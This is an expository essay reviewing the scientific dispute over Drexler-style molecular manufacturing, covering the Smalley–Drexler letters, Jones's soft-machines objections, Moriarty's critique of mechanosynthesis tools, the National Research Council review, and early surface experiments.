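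Drexler was right about his technical work, but Smalley had not invented the picture of machines that handle single atoms. Feynman had talked about placing atoms one by one, and supporters of nanotechnology often described it that way. Drexler later told GiveWell that building "atom by atom" was a technically inaccurate popularisation of his idea. Smalley's article was a fair answer to the popular version, but its conclusion covered assemblers of every kind.

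In his reply, Smalley apologised if he had misrepresented Drexler. He took the letter as agreement that atom-picking fingers could never work, and Drexler did not dispute this in anything he wrote afterwards. Smalley also conceded that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used tools like enzymes or ribosomes.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, later described this as a retreat on the central scientific issue. Yet Smalley had already held the same view in the 1997 interview, where he said that an assembler's finger could not build with atoms by itself, but that with a catalyst or enzyme at its end, "I think you can do it." The word "never" in his 2001 article is hard to reconcile with that remark. His new argument in 2003 was about what an enzyme-tipped machine could make.

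### Smalley's argument about water

Smalley began by asking where the enzymes would come from. If a living cell inside the robot produced them, the robot would also need to contain water and nutrients. He then asked how the robot would select the right enzyme, hold it correctly, detect when the enzyme was damaged and correct mistakes. These are engineering questions that a designer could in principle answer one by one.

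Smalley then argued more generally that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and therefore cannot build anything that is chemically unstable in water. He listed crystalline silicon, steel, copper, aluminium and titanium among the materials that biology cannot make. An assembler that depended on water would have the limits and weaknesses of a living thing, while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that, in his view, chemists had failed to find for centuries. He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

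Diamond is not on Smalley's list, although Drexler's designs depend on materials like it. The list also fits its premise badly, because copper pipes and steel pans hold water for years. Water causes more trouble during construction, because a carbon atom with unused bonds, ready to join a growing diamond, would also react with any water molecule that reached it. This version of the argument covers diamond, and Drexler could accept it, since *Nanosystems* places the diamondoid stage in a sealed, unreactive environment. The disagreement is then about whether precise chemistry can work without water.

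### Enzymes outside water

Smalley's claim that enzymes work only in water was already out of date when he made it. The Foresight Institute pointed to a 1984 paper in *Science* by Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov, who found that enzymes can work in organic solvents containing almost no water. Chemists have since used many families of enzymes in pure organic solvents, according to *Continuous Flow Bioamination of Ketones in Organic Solvents at Controlled Water Activity*, though the enzymes still need a small, critical amount of water.

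The amount of water an enzyme needs varies greatly. Chemists measure it as water activity, which is 1 for pure water and 0 for a perfectly dry environment. *Comparison of lipases and glycoside hydrolases as catalysts in synthesis reactions* gives the example of a mould's lipase, an enzyme that normally splits fats, which remains active at 0.0001. An enzyme from almonds shows no measurable activity below about 0.67.

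A protein has to flex to work, and water loosens it. *Increasing importance of protein flexibility in designing biocatalytic processes* explains that an enzyme becomes very rigid in a nearly dry solvent. The rigidity makes it tough, and one lipase survived 100 °C in a solvent that was 99 per cent organic. But the rigidity also usually makes the enzyme a much poorer catalyst than it is in water.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Graphene oxide enabled long-term enzymatic transesterification in an anhydrous gas flux*, ran an enzyme without any liquid. They mixed a lipase with graphene oxide, thin carbon sheets carrying oxygen-containing groups, and freeze-dried the mixture into a porous solid. Through this solid they passed dry nitrogen carrying the vapours of two chemicals that the enzyme turns into a perfume ingredient. At a water activity of zero, the enzyme worked at 67 per cent of the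 highest rate it reached in the gas. The same enzyme as a plain dried powder was inactive. The supported enzyme ran for 500 hours without losing activity, and two other lipases also worked on graphene oxide in dry gas.

Xu and colleagues traced the effect to hydroxyl groups on the sheets, each an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom. These groups form hydrogen bonds with the protein, as water would, and help it keep its shape. Smalley had asked how anyone could replace what water does for an enzyme. For these enzymes, a solid surface filled enough of water's role.

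Even so, the experiment is not enough to support Drexler's case. Cells made the enzyme in water, and the researchers prepared the solid in water before drying it. The product was an ester, a common kind of organic compound, and running the reaction in gas did not enable the lipase to make silicon or diamond. Smalley's premise about enzymes was false, but these exceptions do not refute his narrower conclusion that known enzymes will not make the hard materials of modern technology.

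### Chemistry with no liquid

In his second letter, Drexler rejected the choice between a wet assembler and an unknown chemistry. His nanofactories would rely on mechanosynthesis, which he also called machine-phase chemistry, and would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming robots. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reacting ones would supply effects that chemists usually get from a solvent or a catalyst.

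Drexler argued that such reactions should be fast and clean. Two molecules held in line bump together in the right orientation each time they vibrate, more than a trillion times a second, so a machine that took a microsecond over each step would give them over a million tries. It would also keep other molecules away, which would prevent most side reactions. He used transition-state theory, the standard way of estimating reaction speeds from energy barriers, to conclude that suitable reactants could go through a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches.

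Drexler also answered Smalley's objection about materials. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and carbon nanotubes, some of them by chemical vapour deposition, in which reactive gases leave a solid film on a surface with no liquid present. Smalley knew that interesting structures can form without water, because his own fullerenes were first found in carbon vapour.

But chemical vapour deposition relies on random collisions and works best for films and crystals with a repeating pattern. Experiments on surfaces come closer to what Smalley had asked for, an enzyme's selectivity in a dry setting. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) briefly describes on-surface synthesis, in which organic molecules lie on a metal and react when researchers apply light, heat or the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), an instrument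 that images and alters surfaces atom by atom.

Some of these experiments predate the letters. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) mentions a group that used an STM tip in 2000 to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois learned to remove chosen atoms from a hydrogen-coated silicon surface with a current from the tip. Only the bare spots then react, and Australian researchers used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal.

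So researchers had already done dry chemistry at a chosen site when Smalley called it a vast area that had eluded chemists. The process was slow and difficult, and it worked for only a few reactions on flat, very clean surfaces. Drexler's letter cited no experiment in which a machine built a three-dimensional part this way, because there had been none.

### How many reactions would work

In his last letter, Smalley complained that Drexler had left chemistry behind and gone back to a "mechanical world". He wrote that a reaction follows a path through a space with many dimensions, while a robot arm can push in only a few directions. Pressing two molecules together, he argued, will cause some reaction, but usually the wrong one. Drexler had said that a designer who gets the wrong product can change the positions, the reactants or the neighbouring groups, or build something else. Smalley replied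 that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of conditions and products would work reliably.

This objection is much better than the fat fingers one, but its claim is much weaker. A few reactions do work, so no law of physics forbids the machine. The question is whether those reactions are varied enough to build useful parts, including the machine's own.

They would also have to be extremely reliable, because errors add up. A machine that misplaced one atom in a million would make at least one mistake in more than 98 per cent of parts the size of Drexler's arm, which has 4 million atoms. Some mistakes would be harmless, and a factory could test parts and throw out bad ones, but an error in a bearing or at the tip of a tool might matter a great deal.

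Transition-state theory gives a rough estimate of what Drexler's standard requires. Suppose the standard is one failure in 10¹⁵ steps, with each step taking a microsecond at room temperature. Molecules held together make roughly 10¹³ attempts to react each second, and an attempt succeeds with probability *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the energy barrier and *kT* is the thermal energy. The wanted reaction must have a barrier below about 50 zeptojoules to finish that reliably. A wrong reaction that stays possible for the whole microsecond must have a barrier above about 210 zeptojoules. For comparison, pulling apart two bonded carbon atoms takes about 500 zeptojoules.

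Those figures leave plenty of room for reactions that qualify. But a designer would have to check every competing reaction at every kind of site on the part, including corners and half-finished edges, and an error of 40 zeptojoules in a calculation changes the predicted reaction rate by a factor of more than 10,000. Slower steps, cooling or a tolerance for defects would relax the requirements. In the letters, neither Smalley nor Drexler estimated how many reactions a factory would need or how many were known to work. Merkle complained that Smalley ignored the published calculations on tools for building diamond. Those calculations did exist, but they covered only a handful of reactions, too few to show how many would qualify in total.

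Smalley then took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as silent agreement that assemblers were impossible. That does not follow, because a design may be missing either because the machine is unworkable or because nobody has finished designing it. Freitas and Merkle observe that a proof of impossibility would have to rule out every possible design. Supporters needed only one working design, but they had no complete design to show.

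Drexler also only partly answered many of Smalley's practical questions. He listed computers, noise margins and spare components as ways to handle damage and errors, and referred readers to *Nanosystems*. These are sensible methods that engineers use in ordinary factories, but whether they would be enough in a nanofactory depends on error rates that nobody had measured.

### Fear and public money

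Smalley ended by describing a recent talk to about 700 pupils near Houston, who had been asked to write essays on why they were "nanogeeks". He read the best 30, and nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. Most of those writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he promised that such robots would never exist.

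The story is about the effects of Drexler's warnings and has no bearing on whether the machines would work. Baum wrote in his introduction that Smalley's objections went beyond science, because Smalley believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler had political aims too. He argued that trying to calm the public with false claims of impossibility would fail and could bring a backlash against Smalley's colleagues, and that a country that didn't develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming itself. Both men had reasons to want their own answer to be true, so their motives are a poor guide to who was right.

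Drexler's insistence on fixed factories did not fully answer the fear either. The Foresight Institute said in its commentary on the exchange that any sufficiently capable manufacturing technology could produce dangerous self-replicating machines, though somebody would have to build them deliberately. A factory design with no free-roaming replicators removes the risk of an accident with them but offers little protection against someone who sets out to build them.

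The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, wrote that the two men had talked past each other and called on the government to settle the matter with a proper study. Drexler had also requested a study in both his letters, but Smalley did not address the request in his replies.

### The National Research Council's review

Congress had come close to ordering such a study. An earlier version of the 2003 law that funded nanotechnology research called for a review of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term. The final version called only for a review of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules in a fluid form structures by themselves. Self-assembly was already in use, so there was little need to review it. The New Atlantis reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

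The job went to a committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, which held a workshop in February 2005 and published its report the next year. The committee soon answered the question in the law. It found that self-assembly can make materials and simple devices but cannot correct errors, so the proportion of good products falls towards zero as the number of parts rises. The committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether people could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision.

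It did not adopt Smalley's view that assemblers are impossible. It stated that many scientists foresee a distant future in which people can build nearly any stable chemical structure from the bottom up. It also listed examples that count against his argument about water, including enzymes that work at temperatures and pressures far outside those of ordinary life.

The committee did not adopt Drexler's confidence either. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, it declined to rely on his performance figures. It also pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable once it existed, but not how to make it, and that the tools for making it did not exist. It added that most scientists and engineers who work at the nanoscale shared its view that prediction was premature.

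The committee called Drexler's work visionary engineering analysis and compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and to the study of space elevators hung from carbon nanotube cables. The comparisons are apt because in 2006 nobody could calculate whether molecular manufacturing would turn out like rockets, which reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, or like space elevators, for which nobody has yet made a cable that is strong and long enough.

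So the committee asked for experiments. It wanted researchers to identify directions biochemists were not already following, define the basic laboratory steps the long-term goals depended on, and propose small studies that would be useful in their own right if they succeeded. It recommended funding people who could produce demonstrations and connect them to the theoretical models. The Foresight Institute welcomed the report in *national academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. Its commentator admitted that some supporters might have wanted more, but called the result "quite good" compared with earlier reports from Washington.

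## The case that only soft, wet machines work at this scale

Richard Jones accepts far more of Drexler's case than Smalley did. In a passage from *Soft Machines* (2004) quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, he writes that he does not think Drexler's approach contradicts any physical law. But he thinks its supporters underestimate how much heat and sticky surfaces would interfere with stiff, diamond-like machinery. Jones argues that cells cope with both because their machines are soft and work in water, and that engineers who want powerful molecular machines should copy them.

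Jones, in *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology*, describes soft matter as material whose typical interaction energies are comparable to thermal energy. Heat at ordinary temperatures can reshape such a material, but it almost never breaks a bond in diamond.

### How cells use heat and stickiness

At a public debate in Nottingham in August 2005, published as *Nanotechnology* (Scott, Jones and Moriarty, 2005), Jones explained the difference through the laws of motion. Mechanical engineers rely on Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. Inside a cell, drag from the water is so strong that inertia hardly matters. A bacterium that stopped swimming would coast for less than the width of an atom. The force on a moving part in the cell equals a friction coefficient times the part's velocity, plus a random force from the water molecules that keep hitting it.

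Biology exploits these conditions. Muscle proteins change shape because water molecules knock them from one form into another. Proteins with sticky patches assemble themselves because the water shakes them about until matching patches meet and hold. The rotary enzyme ATP synthase converts energy with more than 95 per cent efficiency, according to Jones. A stiff replacement might run faster or deliver more power for its size, but it could be only slightly more efficient.

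John Storrs Hall, then chief scientist at the software company Nanorex, drew the opposite conclusion from the same enzyme, ATP synthase. He argued that physics at this scale favours mechanical engineering, because ATP synthase has a rotor and a shaft and bacteria have propellers, while cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers. His examples show that wheels work at this scale, but they give no reason to prefer stiff materials, since both the enzyme and the bacterial propeller are made of protein.

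Jones expects soft machines to lead to a radical nanotechnology, which would either take working parts from cells or copy their principles in synthetic materials. He guessed that a real nanobot would look "something like a bacterium".

### How far heat moves a part

The estimate that Drexler's arm strays by about 0.013 nanometres comes from a formula that takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose a part sits on a spring of stiffness *s*. Moving it a distance *x* stores an energy of ½*sx*². At temperature *T*, the chance of finding the part with energy *E* falls off as *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), so the chance of finding it at *x* falls off as *e*^(−*sx*²/2*kT*). This is a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of *kT*/*s*. The typical displacement is the square root of the variance:

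√(*kT*/*s*)

At 300 K (27 °C), *kT* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Thermal motion therefore displaces a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres, and one with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre by about 0.2 nanometres. Bonded carbon atoms are 0.154 nanometres apart, so the stiffer part stays close to its target atom, but the softer one can move far enough to reach neighbouring atoms.

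Neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart. The table gives the chance that a tip aimed at one atom is off to the side by more than half that distance at any given instant.

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement at 300 K (nanometres) | Chance of straying more than halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.013 | about 1 in 10²¹ |
| 12.5 | 0.018 | about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁰ |
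| 10 | 0.020 | about 1 in 200 million |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | about 4 in 5 |

The odds change so sharply because stiffness appears in the exponent. If Drexler's arm, the stiffest case in the table, holds a tool as springy as the arm itself, the two together have half the stiffness, and the tip becomes more than ten billion times as likely to stray. A stray tip causes an error only if it reacts in the wrong place. But Drexler wanted about one failure in 10¹⁵ steps, and a small loss of stiffness can be enough to miss that target.

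Jones raised this problem in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, posted at the end of 2005 on his blog, also called Soft Machines. He agreed that *Nanosystems* sets out the right method for calculating thermal noise, but said the book applies it to only one engineering design, the tip of the arm. Such machines need a tip that strays by less than an atom's width, but that may not be enough. Computer simulations of molecular gears also tended to pin the structure at fixed points, whereas in a real machine the mountings would wobble too.

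Even diamond bends easily when it is long and thin. A diamond rod 10 nanometres long and 1 nanometre thick, held at one end, has a sideways stiffness of only about 0.25 newtons per metre, so its free end strays by about 0.13 nanometres. But stiffness rises with the fourth power of thickness, so a rod 3 nanometres thick has a stiffness of about 20 newtons per metre, and its end strays by 0.014 nanometres. A protein rod of that size, several hundred times less stiff, would stray by about a quarter of a nanometre.

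The formula therefore supports Drexler's choice of material and his stubby arm. It also supports Jones's warning that a machine of ordinary design can't be expected to hold its shape when shrunk. Slender levers and thin shafts have to be made thicker or braced, which leaves less room for everything else. Soft machines mostly avoid the problem. An enzyme's pocket closes around a molecule and holds it in place by contact, so flexing in the rest of the protein matters much less.

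Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* had already dealt rigorously with the criticisms in *Soft Machines* about positional uncertainty. That seems right for the arm, but it does not settle Jones's question about whole mechanisms. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, noted that probe microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. Heat therefore does not rule out precise positioning, but a microscope holds its tip with a large, stiff instrument, while the disputed machines would have to use parts a few nanometres thick.

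Cooling also helps, because the typical displacement at 3 K is a tenth of its value at room temperature. Jones said at Nottingham that he could imagine Drexler's machines working at 3 K in an extremely good vacuum.

### Surfaces that stick, rearrange and rub

Small objects have a lot of surface for their volume, and surfaces attract each other. With a typical attraction of 0.1 joules per square metre, separating a contact patch 10 nanometres square would take about 2,400 times the thermal energy, so heat would practically never shake it loose. This sticking already disables many micrometre-sized silicon machines. Freitas and Merkle reply that designers of molecular machines have known about it since Feynman's lecture and have allowed for it in their calculations. A bearing never has to pull its surfaces apart, and if the attraction stays the same as the bearing turns, it does not resist the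 motion.

Sticking is harder to avoid in the body, where proteins cling to almost anything. Jones stressed this in a 2008 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, and Freitas and Merkle answered him in a letter that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They said that chemists can already control how proteins stick to small particles, and that diamond is inert and compatible with the body. Jones replied on his blog in 2009, in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, that brush-like polymer coatings keep proteins off well in the laboratory but much less well in the body. He added that the body tolerates diamond-like implants because the proteins that stick to them are mostly harmless. So a diamond device in the blood would soon be coated in protein, which might not matter for a sealed tank but could block a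 pump whose pockets have to touch the blood.

A bare surface can also change by itself. An atom inside a diamond has four neighbours, but an atom at a freshly cut surface has fewer, so the surface atoms often shift and bond to one another, which physicists call reconstruction. Jones cited quantum-mechanical simulations in which diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged their surfaces spontaneously, even at low temperature. He also cited work that found graphite-like carbon on the surfaces of small diamond clusters. A gear whose surface rearranged in this way would change shape and might seize.

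Freitas and Merkle replied that most small diamond crystals keep their structure if other atoms, usually hydrogen, cap the loose bonds. Adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of diamond fully capped with hydrogen, is good evidence for this. *The hard limits of hard nanotech* points out that it melts at about 270 °C and crystallises again without turning into graphite. Diamond itself is only metastable because graphite has slightly less energy, but the energy barrier between them is so high that diamonds last for geological ages.

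A diamond-like part can keep the shape its designer chose without having the lowest possible energy, as long as the energy barrier around that shape is high enough. Adamantane is not evidence that a gear has such a barrier. Gears have strained bonds and odd corners, and a machine that builds one must keep removing hydrogen from the places where it adds carbon. Jones expected compact shapes to fare better than exotic ones, which would leave some workable parts, though fewer than the drawings suggest.

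Friction takes energy away from the intended motion. When a moving part stretches bonds so far that they stop behaving like ideal springs, some of the energy passes into random vibrations, which are heat. Jones wrote that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low wherever they could be compared with detailed simulations.

Defenders could also cite experiments that found extremely low friction between nested carbon nanotubes. Sliding surfaces whose atoms do not line up can have almost no friction, an effect called superlubricity. Alex Zettl and his colleagues had mounted a gold rotor on nested nanotubes and turned it with a voltage. Jones answered that superlubricity depends on rigid surfaces, and that diamond parts a few nanometres across would be less rigid than large blocks. Hall thought efficiencies above 99 per cent were feasible, but admitted that a bad design could overheat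 within milliseconds.

Even an efficiency of 99 per cent may be too low for machines as powerful as Drexler's. *Nanosystems* says that motors could convert more than a billion watts per cubic centimetre. At that efficiency, each cubic centimetre would give off 10 million watts of heat, a hundred times what the book's cooling system can remove. Running the motors more slowly would fix this. If drag rises in proportion to speed, running at a tenth of the speed cuts the heat to a hundredth, while the motors still deliver 100 million watts. Higher friction would therefore make the machines slower and less powerful long before it made them useless.

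Another problem is that nobody has designed the motor atom by atom. It would carry charge between different materials by letting electrons jump across small gaps. The current falls roughly tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres of gap, so wobble in the parts would affect it strongly. Atoms at the surface of any metal in the motor might also rearrange.

### Keeping water and oxygen out

Drexler's machines need a clean interior because stray molecules could react with exposed tools or jam moving parts. Jones thought contamination was a more serious problem than friction. Freitas and Merkle replied that sealed housings would protect the gears.

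A small sealed space is easy to keep empty. At ordinary pressure, a cubic micron of air holds about 24 million molecules. At the pressure of a good laboratory vacuum chamber, the same volume would hold a few millionths of a molecule on average, so it would nearly always be empty. But a useful machine has to take in raw materials and let out products, and each opening could let in unwanted molecules.

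Jones compared the problem with a computer chip, which is made in a very clean room but used in dusty offices. A chip works there because it is sealed and exchanges only electrical signals with the outside, whereas a medical nanobot would have to exchange molecules. Cells have selective pumps, but these are flexible and make mistakes that a cell can tolerate. Jones asked for a design in rigid materials that would admit one kind of molecule and exclude all water and oxygen.

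He himself later pointed out that perfect separation is impossible, because the energy it needs rises without limit as the last impurities disappear. But the energy rises slowly, and in the ideal case each tenfold gain in purity takes only about 2.3 *kT* per molecule. A designer has to decide how pure the supply needs to be. If an arm places a million molecules a second and one in a million is wrong, it receives a wrong molecule about once a second. Three filters in a row, each letting through one wrong molecule in a million, would together let through one in 10¹⁸, provided they fail independently.

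The filters in Drexler's plan are the same pocketed wheels that Freitas used as pumps in the respirocyte. At Nottingham, David Forrest, the president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, presented them as the point where molecules pass from random motion outside to controlled motion inside. He admitted that hydrogen would slowly seep through diamond-like walls and that cosmic rays would occasionally wreck a conveyor belt. His answer on contamination also assumed that engineers could already build with atomic precision, which is reasonable for a mature factory but does not help with building the first one.

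Jones overstated the problem in his 2008 article when he wrote that if rigid nanomachines worked only in the cold and in a vacuum, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". Chip factories also need conditions that their products do not, and a nanofactory could run inside a vacuum chamber and make solid parts that work in air. But a replicator that fed itself outdoors would need, from the start, openings that reliably let in raw material and kept out contaminants, so contamination is a much worse problem for the free-roaming machines in stories about AI than for the fixed factories in *Nanosystems*.

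### Moriarty's letters to Phoenix

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with probe microscopes, asked how anyone would make the first tool. Freitas had published a scheme in 2004 for building diamond with a microscope tip, and Moriarty criticised it in an eight-page letter to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group concerned with molecular manufacturing and its consequences. Jones summarised the letter that December in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* and later published the full 56-page correspondence in a post with the same title.

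The tool in Freitas's scheme is a small molecule that would deliver carbon atoms to a diamond surface. A microscope cannot grip a single molecule, so the molecule needs a handle. Freitas proposed making the handle by laying the molecule on a surface and growing an upside-down pyramid of diamond on it from a gas. Moriarty replied that experimenters had grown diamond from seed molecules but had never grown the pyramid. Phoenix pointed to a second method, pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule until the two bonded. But Freitas had written that this method would give poor control over the tool's position, orientation and stiffness, all of which a positional tool depends on.

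They also argued about a drawing in *Nanosystems* in which two tools meet at right angles over a single hydrogen atom. One tool weakens the atom's bond and the other pulls the atom off. Moriarty objected that real tips are too blunt for this. Even tips with a radius of one nanometre, far sharper than most, would collide before both reached the atom. This is a more specific version of Smalley's fat fingers problem, and a much better argument, because anyone can check it against a particular tool and reaction.

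Another participant in the online discussion replied that the drawing shows tools from a mature technology, so the bluntness of today's tips does not count against it. This is a good defence of the finished machine, but someone still has to make the first sharp tool with blunt ones, and the drawing does not show how to do that.

Moriarty also worried about reliability. In a simulation, one proposed tool placed its pair of carbon atoms correctly about 20 per cent of the time. At that rate, ten correct placements in a row would happen about once in ten million attempts. Freitas, Merkle and colleagues later reported calculations showing much more reliable placement at room temperature. Jones welcomed the calculations but said they did not address noise in complicated mechanisms.

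Jones thought the letters showed that Drexler's supporters habitually answered every failure with "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". Engineers can reasonably try alternatives, but each material or reaction that fails leaves a narrower technology, further from the early promise of building almost anything. In *Quotations for the week*, Jones reduced the task to a few operations: clear a chosen spot on a surface, fetch a building block, bond it there, and cap the surface again if necessary. A surface that rearranges whenever it is bare would disrupt this sequence at the first step, so he expected surface physics to limit the choice of materials.

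The correspondence made Moriarty more sceptical of Drexler's larger vision, and he warned that one successful placement cycle would not "open the flood gates" to molecular manufacturing. He still agreed to work with Freitas, and later experimented with diamond before turning to silicon.

### Whether flesh is weak because of its bonds

Writers on AI risk revived the dispute about soft and hard materials in 2023. Yudkowsky had argued that flesh is weaker than diamond because a structure fails at its weakest joints, and the weakest joints in protein machinery are held together by "static cling". The blogger bhauth replied in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (2023) that this confuses the strength of a bond with the strength of a material.

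A material's strength depends on whether it is pulled, crushed or struck. A large diamond withstands blows less well than some protein materials do. Many woods are stronger than bone under tension, but bone is stronger under compression. Spider silk can be stronger than steel of the same thickness. A protein's backbone is a chain of covalent bonds, and in silk these chains line up in the direction of the pull.

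Weak joints can also carry heavy loads if they are large enough. In wood, forces pass between strong cellulose fibres largely through weak attractions. Suppose the attraction along a fibre's surface is a hundred times weaker, per unit area, than the fibre. The load the joint can carry grows with the length of the overlap, so an overlap fifty times the fibre's radius can carry as much as the fibre can. Engineers use the same principle when they set carbon fibres in glue.

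As evidence that real diamond is weaker than its reputation suggests, bhauth cited diamond films a quarter of a millimetre thick that broke at tensions of 230 to 410 megapascals. *Nanosystems* gives an expected strength of more than 50,000. Most of the gap probably comes from flaws, because strength is inversely proportional to the square root of the size of the largest crack. At a typical toughness for diamond, a crack about 50 micrometres deep would limit the strength to about 400 megapascals, while one 5 nanometres deep would limit it to about 40,000. The films are therefore good evidence against giant diamond towers, but poor evidence about the strength of a flawless part a few nanometres across.

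Yudkowsky had accepted part of this, saying that bone is weaker than diamond more because of fault lines and irregular structure than because of weak bonds. In the comments on bhauth's post, a defender proposed composites of diamond and other forms of carbon, with an internal structure that stops cracks, so that bond strength would again be the limit. Materials scientists have already made diamond composites several times as tough as ordinary diamond, so brittleness looks like a design problem.

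The chemical part of bhauth's reply is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky saw the lack of diamond bones as a sign that evolution searches poorly. According to bhauth, cells cannot make diamond because the chemistry does not suit enzymes. Most carbon atoms in a diamond bond to four other carbons. Many reactions that join carbon atoms pass through a temporary double bond, which a carbon with three fixed neighbours cannot form. The fourth bond therefore needs a very reactive intermediate, which an enzyme would struggle to stabilise. The growing crystal would also block more than half the space around the reaction site. A commenter who had suggested an enzyme route conceded that it would be very hard.

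If bhauth is right, the absence of diamond in living things is weak evidence about whether diamond machines would work, but good evidence that they would be hard to build starting from biology. Proteins might be able to build the frame of a better tool but not perform the reaction that makes diamond. bhauth also claims that no microscopic system could make the reactive intermediates, because they require extreme conditions and large containers. The recent experiments on silicon weaken that claim, since the carbon pairs in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* came from molecules lying on a surface. But the microscope and its vacuum chamber were large, so nobody has yet shown that a microscopic machine could do the same.

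Another commenter asked why strength mattered. A machine that eats forests can lie flat on the ground and doesn't need to be stronger than a tree. Strength would matter for armour, aircraft or sharp tools, but much less for self-copying, which algae do without being strong.

### Separating "hard to build" from "cannot work"

Jones conceded in 2009 that none of his objections proved physical impossibility. *IEEE Spectrum* had claimed on its contents page that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics", but the Foresight Institute noted that his article never said so. He questions whether complete designs would work and whether anyone could develop them starting from present tools.

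To show that rigid machines cannot work, a critic would need a limit that holds for every design. The formula for thermal displacement nearly provides one for slender parts at room temperature, since a designer can only make them thicker, shorter or colder. Nobody has found a comparable limit for friction, surface stability or contamination. The known remedies for each problem make the machine slower, bulkier or less versatile. Enough of these remedies together could still make it worse than a cell at everything that matters, but no one has calculated their combined effect on a complete design.

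Jones proposed studies that would start to do so. Chemists would calculate whether particular gears keep their shape by finding their energies and then simulating them with software that lets bonds break. Others would simulate a whole mechanism at working temperature, with its mountings free to wobble, and measure how quickly it heats up. He said that if he were refereeing a proposal for a $50 million programme, he would reject it but offer $2 million for this preliminary work. Supporters at the Nanofactory Collaboration have kept their own list of problems since 2001 and added Moriarty's and Jones's criticisms to it. But the Foresight Institute, in *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, noted a lack of substantial effort since 2008 to resolve these problems.

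If every gear that anyone tried collapsed into graphite, or every mechanism overheated even at low speed, that would be strong evidence against rigid machines. If the parts ran well in simulation but nobody could make the first tool, Moriarty would be right about the obstacles to building such machines, though Drexler could still be right that they would work once built. The selective valve may be the most useful test for arguments about replicators, because a factory can run inside a laboratory's vacuum chamber, but a rigid machine that collects its own raw materials in the open needs a working valve.

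## Whether single atoms and bonds can be placed mechanically: the experiments

Moriarty had asked how anyone would make the first tool. Only experiments could answer that, and for most of the dispute there were hardly any to cite. But in 2025 and 2026, a Canadian company reported removing single hydrogen and silicon atoms from a crystal's surface, and adding carbon atoms two at a time, by pressing specially made molecules against chosen spots.

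Experimenters have been moving single atoms for decades. In 1990 researchers at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) to write the company's initials in xenon atoms on a nickel surface. Xenon is nearly inert and sticks only weakly to the metal, so the experiment showed fine positioning but involved no strong bonds. In 2003 another team moved selected silicon atoms on a silicon surface, as a computational physicist who blogs as titotal recounts in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). The team broke the covalent bonds between these atoms and their neighbours with mechanical force alone. But the team used an ordinary microscope tip, and nobody had designed the arrangement of atoms at its end.

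### The Nottingham diamond project

IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports that Moriarty complained that nobody had done a single mechanosynthesis experiment, not even the basic step of pulling a hydrogen atom off diamond. He then set out to do it himself, with £1.53 million over five years from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, according to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally*. The experiments began in October 2008 and were meant to test tools that Freitas and Merkle had designed on paper. Freitas and Merkle's institute was an official partner, according to the Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)*.

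Moriarty's group gave up on diamond after getting only a few blurred images in ten months. It had planned to use an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between a sharp tip and a surface, because it wanted to drive reactions by force. When titotal wrote, apparently only one group had ever seen single atoms on diamond with this kind of microscope. Without such images, nobody could aim at a particular atom or check afterwards whether a reaction had worked.

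Moriarty later explained why diamond is harder to work with than silicon. An experimenter who spoils a tip while working on silicon can usually repair it on the spot, by applying a voltage pulse or pushing the tip into the surface until fresh silicon coats the end. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back. A good diamond surface also takes much more work to prepare. Clean silicon is easy to prepare because a current through the crystal heats it to about 1,200 °C and leaves large flat terraces when it cools.

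The Nottingham group had more success after switching to silicon. Atoms on a bare silicon surface form pairs called dimers, and each dimer tilts to one side. The researchers used a tip to push dimers from one tilt to the other, which made a very small mechanical switch, but they never transferred any carbon.

The group never got far enough to try the diamond reactions, so this failure is not evidence against them. It does show that a project can stall on something that calculations of reaction energies leave out.

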